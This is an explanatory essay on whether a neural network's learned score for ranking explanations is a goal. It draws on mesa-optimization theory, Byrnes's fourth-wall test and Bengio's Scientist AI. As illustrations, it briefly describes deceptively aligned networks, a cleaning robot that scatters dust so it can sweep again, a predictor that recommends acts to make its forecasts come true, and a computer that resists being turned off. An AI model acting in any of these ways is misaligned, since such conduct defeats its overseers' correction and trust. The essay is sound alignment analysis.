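# Whether a Learned Criterion for Ranking Hypotheses Is a Goal of the Network

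## Background: how a network can search over explanations

A neural network is a program controlled by a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the program does some task well, without anyone specifying the method it should use. When the task is to predict or explain data, the network may learn to search. It generates several candidate explanations, computes a score for each, and bases its answer on the ones that score best. Researchers in AI safety want to know whether such a score is a goal of the network, in the sense of a preference about how the world turns out. If it is, the network's answers may shift toward those that help bring about the preferred outcome, even if they are inaccurate. If the score only ranks explanations, a bad score makes the answers worse but doesn't steer them toward an outcome in the world. The two cases are easy to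 confuse because both involve a search for high scores.

### Hypotheses and their probabilities

A hypothesis is a candidate explanation of the data, specific enough to imply probabilities for what an observer will see. Bayesian inference attaches two numbers to it. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone has looked at the data. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data that then came in. Multiply the two, divide by the sum of the same product over every rival hypothesis, and the result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after taking the data into account:

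posterior(h) = prior(h) × likelihood(h) ÷ Σ [prior(h′) × likelihood(h′)], where the sum runs over all hypotheses h′

Suppose the grass is wet one morning, and the possible causes are rain, a sprinkler and melted snow. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that at most one of them occurs on any night. On the 48 nights in a hundred when none occurs, the grass stays dry.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of wet grass | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Score from likelihood alone |
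|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Sprinkler | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Melted snow | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Snow explains wet grass exactly as well as rain does, but it is a much less probable explanation because it is fifteen times rarer. The last column leaves out the prior and divides each likelihood by the sum of the three likelihoods, so snow scores the same as rain.

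The mistake also affects predictions. Suppose ice covers the garden path on half the mornings after snow, 2% of mornings after rain and 1% of mornings after the sprinkler has run. Averaging those figures, weighted by the posteriors of the three causes, gives about a 4% chance of an icy path. Using the weights in the last column instead gives 18%, which would lead a householder who trusted it to salt the path unnecessarily. The second estimate is too high because the calculation leaves out a factor and so gives snow too much weight, not because any step favors a world with snow in it.

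A table can hold three hypotheses, but real problems have many more, because the data usually leave some other relevant facts uncertain (whether someone left the hose on, whether the thermometer is broken), and a full explanation has to specify each one. Thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations, each further fact doubles the number, and the formula sums over all of them. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and their probabilistic dependencies, is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximate inference with a guaranteed error bound is NP-hard. Any system that does inference on large problems therefore relies on shortcuts that happen to work for the cases it meets.

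### Training a network to infer

Amortized inference is one such shortcut. It does most of the computation once, during training, so that later inferences can reuse it. *Posterior SBC* (2025) describes two stages. In the first, a simulator repeatedly draws a hypothesis from the prior, draws data from that hypothesis, and passes the pair to the network. In the second, the trained network takes a real observation and returns an approximate posterior, typically in well under a second.

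The training loss is the quantity that the training procedure reduces by changing the weights. *ALINE* (2025), a method that also learns which data to collect next, uses a standard form of it:

L(φ) = −E[ log q_φ(θ | D) ]

Here φ is the network's weights, D is the simulated data, θ is the true explanation of that data, and q_φ(θ | D) is the probability the network assigns to θ given D. E is the average over simulated cases. The loss for each case is the negative logarithm of q_φ(θ | D), and reducing the average loss brings the network's output closer to the true posterior.

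The garden example shows why. In a thousand simulated nights, 448 end in wet grass: 270 through rain, 160 through the sprinkler and 18 through snow. The network receives only the word "wet", so it has to give the same three probabilities each time. If it gives 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, its average loss on those nights is 0.80 (with natural logarithms). The likelihood-only answer has an average loss of 1.10, so training moves the weights away from it. Nobody has to compute a posterior and show it to the network, because the frequencies in the simulation determine which probabilities give the lowest loss.

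*Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), an overview, separates networks of this kind into those that output the parameters of an approximate posterior and those that learn a transformation which makes sampling easier. It also tests whether they can approximate posteriors that fall into disconnected pieces, for which an approximation with a single peak is inadequate. Rival explanations often produce such posteriors, as when either it rained or the sprinkler ran, with nothing in between. Most designs assume one fixed set of priors and likelihoods, but Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained a single network that takes a description of the priors and likelihoods as part of its input. A network like theirs could be given the 0.02 for snow directly, whereas an ordinary one has to learn it from the simulated cases.

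The network's output is still an approximation, and its errors are systematic. Because the network uses one set of weights for every case, it does worse on each than a calculation made for that case alone. *Hybrid predictive coding* discusses this loss, which is usually called the amortization gap. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, used the same idea to explain why people sometimes neglect prior probabilities and sometimes neglect the data. They proposed that the brain learns a model that maps questions to probabilities, that learning makes this model as accurate as possible on average, and that its limited capacity goes mostly to common questions. In their experiment, changing the mix of questions changed which kind of neglect appeared. The subjects were human, but the argument applies to any system that has limited capacity and is trained to do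 well on average, including artificial networks.

A network can neglect the prior even when its capacity is not limited. Suppose the simulator makes rain, sprinkler and snow equally common. The correct posteriors in that simulated garden are 0.35, 0.31 and 0.35, which are the values in the last column of the table. A network can therefore reach the lowest attainable training loss without representing a prior, and it will give the same posteriors in a real garden where snow is rare.

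### Adding a search at run time

An amortized network can do all of this without searching, by mapping "wet" to three probabilities in a single pass, much as a lookup table would. Search begins when the system does further computation on the particular case.

*Explanatory Learning* (2022) gives a simple example. In a problem called Odeen, the system receives some observations and has to judge whether new samples obey a hidden rule. One network, the conjecture generator, proposes a batch of candidate rules. A second network, the interpreter, applies each rule to the observations, and the rule's score is the number of observations it predicts correctly. Much like the last column of the table, this score contains no prior, so plausibility can affect the result only through the rules the generator tends to propose.

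Other systems start from the network's quick guess and improve it step by step. *ELPAC* (2026) estimates how far a patient's disease has progressed, then adjusts the estimate using a score of how well the model accounts for that patient's data. After 50 steps, the correlation between estimated and true stage on synthetic data was about 13% higher than for the initial estimate. In real patients, the correlation with a cognitive test rose by a similar amount, though with a wider margin of error. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) compared ways to divide six units of computation between quick learned stages and corrective refinement steps, in networks that encode and reconstruct images. One learned stage with five refinement steps reconstructed the images better than five learned stages with one refinement step, but ran more slowly. Most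 of the gain came in the first few refinement steps. Ko and Domke also report better accuracy from an optional run-time step, importance sampling, which draws candidates from the network's guess and reweights them by prior times likelihood.

The researchers chose the score in all these systems, so anyone can read it in the code. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) instead trains a network to improve its own answer repeatedly, using its previous answer and a fresh batch of data at each step. Extra steps helped on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Nobody specifies how the network should tell a better answer from a worse one while it runs. It may use an internal score, or it may have learned a rule for improving answers that never compares two of them, and we can't tell which from the code for the training loss.

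### Loss, score and use

A trained network that ranks hypotheses while it runs uses its own scoring criterion, which need not equal the training loss or the posterior. Much of the confusion about such systems comes from treating the training loss as that criterion. The training procedure computes the loss outside the network and uses it to change the weights, and the loss is not used after training stops. In the garden with the balanced simulator, the loss was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true cause, while the criterion could be the likelihood alone. The criterion was still wrong for real gardens, although the loss was as low as it could go.

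How people use the output is a separate matter. The 18% chance of ice might appear on a screen, or it might go to a machine that salts the path whenever the figure passes 10%. The machine and the network together act to keep the path clear, so the system has an aim, but that aim is in the threshold and the salt spreader. Replacing the network's criterion with the correct posterior would make the machine spread less salt, but the salt would still be for keeping the path clear.

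### The Scientist AI proposal

These distinctions matter in practice for Scientist AI, a design that Yoshua Bengio and collaborators proposed in 2025 and that Bengio's organization LawZero is now building. It is meant to provide the benefits of a very capable AI without having goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. A network called the Predictor estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. It can answer directly, or it can work with a second model, the Explainer, which proposes further statements that might explain the matter in question. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages over several such sets. This second mode is designed to search over explanations at run time. The training data distinguish "someone claimed that x" from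 "x", so that the Predictor treats goals expressed in human writing as evidence to explain rather than behavior to copy. Training is also intended to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no update or selection depends on the real-world effects of the model's own predictions.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish the training objective, J, from the Predictor, Q. J reaches zero only when Q matches the posterior exactly. A third symbol, Q̃, stands for what the surrounding software releases, which may be no answer if the predicted risk of harm is too high. They also note that a system built around the Predictor can be an agent even if the Predictor is not. Much of this is still a specification. For instance, they state requirements for the step that labels the training data but don't give a finished algorithm.

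The search relies heavily on the Predictor's score. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that only the Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities, has to be neutral. The part that generates explanations may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the Predictor will judge them. This division is sensible if the score only ranks explanations, but if the score were a goal, the Predictor would not be neutral and the safeguard would be compromised. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* concedes that an accurate Predictor might still have hidden goals.

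Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed when it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained on log likelihood does not, but in their view one that artificially gives double weight to one class does. The garden example shows that the size of an error is a poor guide to whether a preference lies behind it. Doubling the weight of snow in the correct calculation raises its probability from 0.04 to 0.08, a much smaller error than the 0.35 that comes from ignoring priors. Yet only the smaller error singles out snow, since the likelihood-only score treats rain and snow alike when they explain the grass equally well. The classifier also fits the definition only loosely, because a bias toward answering "snow" is not yet a preference for snow on the ground.

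A trained network that runs an epistemic search looks through candidate explanations for the one, or the mixture, that scores best. On its face, this resembles what alignment researchers call a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. The network's scoring criterion ranks hypotheses given the data. The question is whether the criterion also leads the network to choose outputs for their effects on the world, which would make the search world-directed optimization. Suppose the garden network scores explanations by how well they fit the evidence. If good fit were its goal, it might advise the householder to run the sprinkler every night, because wet grass would then be easy to explain. If the score only ranks explanations, it gives the network no reason to recommend running the sprinkler, even if the network badly misjudges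 the snow.

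## How mesa-optimization theory classifies the criterion

Training searches for weights that give a low loss, using gradient descent to adjust them step by step. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term mesa-optimizer for a network that runs a search of its own. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below", because the network's search is one level below the training search that produced it. The training procedure is the base optimizer, and whatever it selects for, such as a low training loss, is the base objective. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the network itself uses to choose between possible outputs. This criterion comes from training rather than from programmers, and training settles on it only because it gave good results on the training data.

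*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, still describes mesa-optimizers much as the original account did, and it explicitly includes models that only predict the next word. A network that ranks explanations for wet grass could therefore qualify, depending on how the definition is worded.

### The definition applied to wet grass

Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer is a system that internally searches through "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar" for those that do best on an objective "explicitly represented within the system".

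The word "internally" means that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Suppose one garden network has stored the answer "rain" for wet grass, while another goes through rain, sprinkler and snow each morning, scores each and reports the highest scorer. They may give the same answer on every wet morning, but only the second can be a mesa-optimizer.

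How much of this counts as a search is less clear. Hubinger and colleagues hold that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers, although a typical classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. A ranker with three named causes does little more than that. With thirty uncertain facts, it can no longer score every combination, so it has to propose some candidates, score them and use the scores to choose the next ones. Almost anyone would call that a search. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), the alignment researcher Abram Demski described the cases in between, from brute-force enumeration, through methods such as binary search that exploit the structure of a problem, to calculus, which gives the solution directly, and finally to lookup tables. He proposed not drawing a line. The definition also fits poorly when a network averages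 over explanations, as the correct calculation of the chance of ice does, because low-scoring explanations then contribute to the answer too.

Hypotheses are not on the paper's list of search spaces, which raises a different doubt about whether the ranker is an optimizer. If the householder asks what wet the grass, the explanation is the output, so the ranker searches over possible outputs, which are on the list. If the householder asks about ice on the path, "snow" is only an intermediate step, and the ranker qualifies only if "or similar" covers hypotheses. But that phrase must be broad, because one of the paper's first examples of an optimizer is a learning algorithm, which searches over network weights, and weights aren't on the list either. When the task is prediction, this example is in effect a search over explanations, because each setting of the weights amounts to a hypothesis about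 the data and the algorithm moves toward settings that fit better.

"Explicitly represented" excludes a network whose answers only look as if a score produced them. An internal quantity is enough if it orders the candidates and that order determines the answer, and it doesn't need a label. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, described a maze program with a variable called "my_utility", which stands for a long path, and a "maximizer" that actually minimizes. Evan Hubinger replied that the program's real objective is the short path it selects, despite the names. Learned networks have no variable names. A garden network might compute how badly each cause fits and keep the lowest value, and its mesa-objective would still be good fit. The count of correct predictions in *Explanatory Learning* also ranks candidates this way, but the researchers chose it, so it isn't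 a mesa-objective.

A learned ranker of wet-grass causes therefore plausibly counts as a mesa-optimizer, and its score as a mesa-objective. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger said that once a model selects from a large space by some criterion, the criterion "has become an objective of sorts". The 2019 paper also defines a system's "goal" as what the system itself optimizes for, and distinguishes this from its purpose, which is what training optimized it to do. The ranker's score is a goal under that definition.

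Ranking hypotheses about the weather doesn't imply that the ranker has any preference about the weather. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about systems that push the world in a consistent and unsafe direction. In a footnote, they say they are assuming that internal search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The assumption is easy to accept for a search over plans, because plans are meant to change something, but it needs an argument for a search over explanations.

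### Why training might produce a ranker

The paper does give an argument for expecting networks to learn to search. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Let P be the total number of bits that training supplies, and N the number of distinct cases the network must handle, each with its own right answer. Let x be the number of bits of search that the network does on a case while running, and f(x) the number of bits that training must spend to build a network capable of it. The optimization that goes into each case is then

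(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Training must spread its remaining effort over all N cases, whereas a run-time search works only on the current case. One more bit of run-time search takes about f′(x) bits of training, which would otherwise give each case f′(x)/N bits. Learning to search is therefore a net gain as long as f′(x) is smaller than N.

In the simplest garden N is 2, because the grass is either wet or dry, and storing two answers will usually take less training than learning to search. If the network instead receives thirty yes-or-no readings from around the garden, N can exceed a billion, and learning to search is worthwhile even if it takes an enormous amount of training. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it assumes that what the network learns for one case doesn't help with another. But it doesn't depend on the network taking actions, so it gives as much reason to expect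 a learned search over explanations as over plans.

### A faulty score as pseudo-alignment

A mesa-objective is robustly aligned if it continues to agree with the base objective in new situations. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. In the paper's example, an agent learns to navigate mazes to reach a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward in training. When the doors are blue and the mazes contain other red objects, the agent that seeks red things navigates competently to those objects instead of the door.

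A criterion for ranking explanations agrees with the training loss if ranking by it produces answers with a low loss. Agreement can't require the two to be equal, because the loss depends on the true cause, which the network doesn't have when it runs. Ranking by likelihood alone produces low-loss answers in the balanced simulator but not in a real garden, so the likelihood-only score is pseudo-aligned.

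The likelihood-only score is a case of proxy alignment, one of several kinds of pseudo-alignment that Hubinger and colleagues distinguish. In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective differs from the base objective but goes along with good performance in training. They illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well, as a side effect of pursuing this proxy, until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner instead cleans the floor as a means of collecting dust, and it abandons the floor when it comes across the soil in a potted plant.

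The likelihood-only ranker is like the sweeping robot because it selects for fit, and a low loss follows. It would be like the dust collector only if it represented the low loss and produced it in order to get something else, which is how the paper describes deceptive alignment. Unlike the ranker, the sweeping robot searches over actions, so it can find the strategy of scattering dust in order to sweep it up. The equivalent for the ranker would be recommending the sprinkler so that wet grass will be easy to explain, but the ranker can't find this strategy because it chooses only among explanations.

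A network is approximately aligned when it has nearly the right objective but represents it imprecisely. For example, a network that uses a prior of 0.03 for snow instead of 0.02 will put the probability of snow at 6% rather than 4%.

In suboptimality alignment, the objective is wrong but a weakness in the search hides the error. The paper's example is a robot that aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and cleans only because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. A ranker can have the same problem. Suppose it scores causes by likelihood alone but draws candidates at random, in proportion to how often each cause occurs in real gardens. It reports the highest-scoring candidate and breaks ties at random. With one candidate, it names snow on about 4% of wet mornings, which is the true frequency. With five candidates the figure rises to 9%, and with a hundred to 49%,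 so giving the network more computing time to draw candidates would make its answers worse.

All these labels describe how a criterion departs from the training loss. They apply both to criteria for explanations and to criteria for actions, so we can't infer which kind a network has from the fact that its score is pseudo-aligned.

### Solving a problem and changing the surroundings

Joar Skalse, one of the paper's co-authors, separated the two cases later in 2019 in a post called *Two Senses of "Optimizer"*. In the first sense, an optimizer is a system that solves an optimization problem, such as a linear-program solver, which finds the best value of a formula under a set of constraints. In the second sense, it is a system that pushes its environment in a particular direction, as people do.

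Solving an optimization problem and optimizing an environment can each occur without the other. If someone connects a linear-program solver to a robot arm, there is no reason to expect its output to push the arm anywhere in particular, unless the connection is unusually clever. A simple reinforcement learner that looks up actions in a table of their values does come to push its environment toward reward, but it runs no optimization algorithm internally. Skalse suggested calling systems that optimize their environment "consequentialist" or "goal-directed". Skalse also criticized Nick Bostrom's argument that a powerful search might begin acquiring resources, because it moves from solving optimization problems to optimizing an environment without explaining the step. In Skalse's terms, the wet-grass ranker solves an optimization problem, but nothing said so far makes it goal-directed.

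In a reply to the post, Hubinger agreed with the distinction but limited its implications. A program that solves problems won't generally turn itself into one that optimizes its environment, but training can make that change, so a network might only solve problems early in training and optimize its environment later. Solving an optimization problem is probably not enough for deceptive alignment, but Hubinger thought it is enough for pseudo-alignment, because every search has an objective, and a network may stay competent in new situations without keeping the right one.

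Hubinger used the word "agent" for that stronger category, defining it as an optimizer that searches over what its own action should be. This boundary differs from Skalse's: the reinforcement learner with the table steers its environment but is not an agent by this definition, because it doesn't search. The definition is also hard to apply to a network whose only actions are its answers. Reporting the hypothesis "it snowed" is an act, so a network that compares possible reports is formally searching over its own actions, even if it compares them only for accuracy. Whether that network steers anything depends on how it scores the reports.

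Another participant proposed that the difference lies in knowledge of the environment. An ordinary solver has no information about the world, but if someone encoded the workings of the world as a formula and used a very powerful solver to find actions that achieve some goal, the solver would look like an optimizer of the second kind. The garden network is a counterexample to the simplest version of this idea, because it has information about rain, sprinklers and snow but uses it to infer a cause of wet grass. The powerful solver uses the same sort of information to find actions that lead to a desired result, so the difference depends more on what a system searches for than on the information it has.

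A more radical objection is that every running program optimizes some part of its environment, even when it seems only to solve a problem, because it is a physical machine that reaches a solution by rearranging matter, starting with its own circuits. On this view, confining those effects to the computer is an engineering problem, and a program that is safe as a mathematical abstraction may still be dangerous when it runs.

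Skalse answered by comparing two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off while it works. The harmless one may be the better solver, so the difference between them is not one of power. Skalse accepted that the boundary may not hold in some cases and thought people should check each one. Another participant added that every machine changes its surroundings just by running, whereas optimizing them means systematically bringing about a certain state. The garden network warms the room a little each time it ranks three causes, but it doesn't rank rain above snow in order to warm the room. The objection is a good reason to examine the hardware and the network's connections to the outside, but it doesn't show that a ranking is a preference.

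### Selection and control

Demski drew a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), written in response to the mesa-optimization paper. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on its quality and throw it away. Only the final choice counts, and evaluating one option doesn't change the value of another. Simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly tests and modifies candidate solutions, is a typical case. A control process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile can't fly a route, see the result and start again, and each turn it makes affects which routes remain.

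The ranker is doing selection, because it can consider snow and discard it without any snow falling, and snow's score is the same whether the network considers it before or after rain. A chess program combines selection with control. Within each turn it examines thousands of moves and discards nearly all of them, but the move it plays is final and changes the rest of the game. Demski regards a search inside a controller as the best known way to build a powerful controller, which is one reason people readily assume that a system that contains a search is trying to control something.

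Demski also connects the distinction to the difference between a map and its territory. A search inside a controller finds the best option according to the controller's model, but how good that option is depends on the world. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, a later post, uses the example of rocks. Someone can compare them directly on a balance, or weigh each one, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. Searching the spreadsheet adds sources of error, such as a scale that drifts or a weight matched to the wrong rock. Ranking explanations is also a search in a map. A bad score puts the wrong explanation at the top but doesn't change the territory.

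Demski objected that the 2019 definition covers only selection. A missile that steers by a model of its target and a fixed formula, without searching, would have no "goal" in the paper's sense. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argued that a system that steers the world just as effectively without searching is just as worrying. Demski proposed a broader category that at first included any highly competent system, then narrowed it to exclude those that are "totally myopic". A totally myopic question-answering system may be misaligned without steering the world in any direction. Demski acknowledged having no settled definition of "totally myopic", so it is unclear exactly which rankers the exception covers.

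### Byrnes's verdict

In *Thoughts on Safety in Predictive Learning* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a network that learns only by prediction and serves as the world model of a larger AI. He thinks that training directly favors mesa-optimizers in such a network, because trying several ways of processing the data and keeping the most promising one is a good way to improve a guess. Probabilistic programming, which searches for the best-fitting model of how the data arose, arguably counts as mesa-optimization too, and Byrnes expects people to build it into future systems deliberately.

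The criterion in such a network may be a poor proxy for accuracy. Byrnes would call such a criterion "an imperfect heuristic for generating postdictions", which are guesses about something already settled, such as the next word of a text written years ago. The network will guess badly on unfamiliar data until gradient descent corrects it, and Byrnes would classify these errors as "a capability problem, not a safety problem".

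Hubinger's scheme seems at first to put the same fault in the opposite category. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger distinguished a model that loses its competence in a new setting from one that stays competent but pursues the wrong objective, and considered the second kind the dangerous one. The likelihood-only ranker in a real garden looks like the second kind, because it reliably finds the cause that best fits the evidence, but fit alone is the wrong standard.

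Byrnes's description fits the ranker better because the ranker's skill produces only explanations, and choosing them by a worse standard just makes them worse. The red-seeking agent, by contrast, can use its skill at mazes to reach red things. A wrong objective is also hard to distinguish from a false belief here, since the correct score includes the prior. A ranker whose objective wrongly omits the prior gives the same answers as one that includes a prior but falsely believes snow is as common as rain, so the householder gets the same bad forecast from either.

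The verdict depends on two premises. First, the network must rank guesses, or ways of making them, by accuracy alone, with no step of its computation occurring because of anticipated effects on the outside world. Second, its mistakes must be correctable, so training must continue and no mistake can do irreversible damage before it is corrected. Byrnes discusses several further conditions that make ranking by accuracy alone more likely.

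| Condition | How it could fail in the garden |
|---|---|
| The answer is settled before the network guesses | The network forecasts tomorrow's grass, and the householder waters according to the forecast |
| Training uses backpropagation, which traces errors only through the intended calculation | Training keeps any random change that raises the recorded accuracy, including one that corrupts the record |
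| Nobody acts on the guesses and feeds the results back without telling the network | The householder salts the path when the network expects ice, and the network trains on the state of the path without information about the salt |
| No simulated agent takes control of the network | The network models a scheming neighbor in such detail that the model's plans begin to direct its computation |

The premise that a bad criterion will be corrected is often false in practice, because many networks run with fixed weights and keep the criterion until someone retrains them. Continued training helps, but Hubinger pointed out on the AXRP podcast that a network always has to respond to a new case before it can learn from it. He worried most about errors that no later feedback could repair, though some wrong predictions do little lasting harm.

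Byrnes classifies the fault by its source, but a fault of capability can still be dangerous, depending on how people use the network's answers. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction to Byrnes's in their safety argument for the Predictor. They exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and concentrate on harm that would require many errors to line up. Yet a bad criterion can make errors line up without any preference behind them. If a ranker counts the prior twice, the probability of snow falls from 4% to 0.3%, and the ranker will tend to underestimate other rare causes in the same way. If people used that network to screen actions for unlikely but serious harms, it would let too many harmful actions through.

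In the discussion under the post, Byrnes called it a "low-confidence hunch" that training would produce a predictor with no computation aimed at affecting the outside world, but was much more confident that such a predictor would be harmless. Hubinger disputed the hunch, arguing that training might produce a deceptively aligned network just because it is a simple solution, even if training doesn't reward influence on the world.

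## Tests for telling a ranking from a preference

Byrnes and Hubinger disagree about what training will produce. To settle this by examining networks, researchers need a way to tell a network that only ranks explanations from one that also has preferences about the world. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests, and their differences are easiest to see if we apply each test to the same two systems. One is the wet-grass ranker, and the other is a chess program that tries sequences of moves on a board in its memory, scores the resulting positions and plays the most promising move.

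### Direction of fit

The oldest test goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows, writing down everything he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the basket holds margarine, the detective should correct the entry, while the shopper should swap the margarine for butter. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a person with an unmet desire tries to change the world to match it.

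Suppose the ranker reports rain, and the householder then enters a rain gauge reading of zero. The ranker changes its answer to the sprinkler, so its ranking behaves like the detective's list. When the chess program is in a position that isn't yet a win, it moves a piece and doesn't change its standard for winning. But it also contains something like a belief, because it lowers its estimate of its chances when the opponent finds a strong reply. One program can contain both directions of fit, so we have to apply the test to each part of a system separately.

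People easily mistake a score over descriptions of the world for a score over worlds, because the two look the same on paper. The ranker scores "rain" at 0.60, "sprinkler" at 0.36 and "snow" at 0.04. A gardener who loves rain, tolerates the sprinkler and hates snow might give them the same scores. The same code would find the highest score in both cases, and the notation doesn't distinguish them either, since some theorists also write preferences as probability distributions. The difference is in how the rest of the system uses the scores. New evidence, such as an empty rain gauge, changes the ranker's scores but not how much the gardener likes rain. Once the search returns "rain", the ranker reports that it rained, while a gardener who controlled the weather would make it rain. Someone who found only the score and the search inside a network couldn't tell whether the score was a ranking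 of hypotheses or a preference.

One participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* applied a similar idea to predictors. A system can reduce its prediction error by changing its predictions or by acting on its surroundings to make the predictions come true. The participant suggested that the system's degree of agency depends on how much it does of each.

Direction of fit is hard to test in a system that can't act. A prisoner who longs for snow will still conclude from a clear sky that it isn't snowing, and can do nothing to change that. The ranker can't make it snow either, so its readiness to revise its answer doesn't prove that it has no preference. *Direction of Fit*, a 1992 paper by the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone, instead explains the difference between belief and desire in terms of background intentions. Roughly, someone who believes that it snowed intends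 not to believe it if it didn't, while someone who wants snow intends that there be snow. This account works for the prisoner, who can intend something without being able to do it. It is harder to apply to a network, because whether the network has any intentions is the point at issue.

### The reason for each step

Byrnes's own test depends on why a computation happens rather than on what the system is able to do. Byrnes sorts the consequences of each processing step by the route they take. Some stay inside the algorithm, and would follow for the same reasons if it ran encrypted in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Others pass through the outside world, as when someone reads the output. An algorithm does "within-universe processing" if no step is more likely to happen because of its anticipated effects outside the algorithm. Byrnes calls anything else "4th-wall-breaking processing",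 after the theatrical term for acknowledging the audience.

The anticipation needn't be an explicit forecast. A robot that learns by trial and error, with no model of its surroundings, might move an arm at random, receive a reward and become more likely to repeat the movement. From then on, the step that moves the arm occurs partly because of its effect outside the algorithm, so the robot breaks the fourth wall. A simulated robot with the same learning algorithm doesn't, because its arm and its reward are both inside the program.

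An attempt to break the fourth wall counts even if it is hopeless, as when someone who suspects that we live in a simulation tries to manipulate whoever runs it. Side effects don't count. A butterfly's wingbeat might help cause a tornado three months later, but the tornado isn't why the butterfly flapped. Self-knowledge alone isn't enough either. Byrnes imagines giving a predictor its own past activations as further data to predict. It could treat them like any other data, without choosing its present activations to make the next ones easier to predict.

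The wet-grass ranker does only within-universe processing. It multiplies 0.02 by 0.9 to score snow, and would do the same in the bunker. A different ranker might lower the sprinkler's score because a householder who read "sprinkler" would disconnect it. That ranker would break the fourth wall, even if its answers were usually right.

The chess program is a less clear case. Against a person, it chooses moves for how it expects the game to go, which depends on the replies of an opponent outside the program. If it plays both sides on a board in memory, it resembles the simulated robot and stays within its universe, though it tries just as hard to win. Byrnes's test therefore detects whether an algorithm's aims reach outside the computer, not whether it has any. That may be more useful to know for safety. But the program can run the same code in both games, so the result depends partly on what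 the board in memory stands for.

Hubinger questioned Byrnes's use of the word "because". If training settles on a deceptive network for its simplicity, the network's weights can be explained without reference to the outside world, so it might seem to qualify as harmless. Byrnes replied that a weight can have two true explanations at once. It may be 1.2345 because that value belongs to the model with the best training score, and also because it is part of a strategy that exploits a flaw in the memory chips. If training would have produced a different weight on chips without the flaw, then the flaw is part of the explanation. This test is definite in principle, but nobody can retrain a large network for every conceivable change to the world, so in practice someone has to work out the reasons from the computation itself. Byrnes accepts this and describes the property as a feature of the network's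 internals that has to hold for every low-level instruction the network executes.

### A goal as a broken symmetry

The Scientist AI proposal's definition of goal-directedness supplies another test. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions a system can take, and so its capacity to change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they are concerned about, so removing one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their design restricts both affordances and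 goal-directedness for redundancy.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such a preference breaks an initial symmetry. A programmer could reverse one sign in the chess program's code and get a program that tries to lose, and nothing about the board shows which version is right. They therefore call a goal an arbitrary choice between an aim and its negation, and infer that a system needs a persistent state to record that choice. By contrast, each question has one correct probability given a model of the world, and a perfectly trained network can't give a different answer to bring about some effect.

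The definition is hard to apply to real networks because they are not perfectly trained. It counts the classifier that gives double weight to one class as having a preference. Suppose a quirk of training has led the ranker to double the weight of snow in the same way. This bias breaks the symmetry between causes and is stored in the ranker's weights, which are a persistent state. Yet the ranker drops snow as soon as the householder reports a warm night, which is how a belief should respond to evidence, and no step in its calculation occurs because of anything that happens outside. The ranker seems to prefer snow by the symmetry test, but by the other two tests it has only misjudged the probability.

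Even a correct posterior has this problem, because it depends on a prior. Bengio and colleagues favor a prior in which a theory's probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state it in some chosen language. In the usual version, each extra bit halves the probability, so choosing a language in which "snow" takes one bit less doubles the weight of snow relative to the other causes. They acknowledge that the choice of language matters. If an arbitrary doubling were enough to count as a preference, any Bayesian reasoner whose prior depended on such a convention would have preferences, including the Scientist AI.

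Counting only a preference for snow on the ground, and not a bias toward the answer "snow", would avoid this problem, but then the double-weighted classifier would have no preference either, and the definition would no longer cover its own example.

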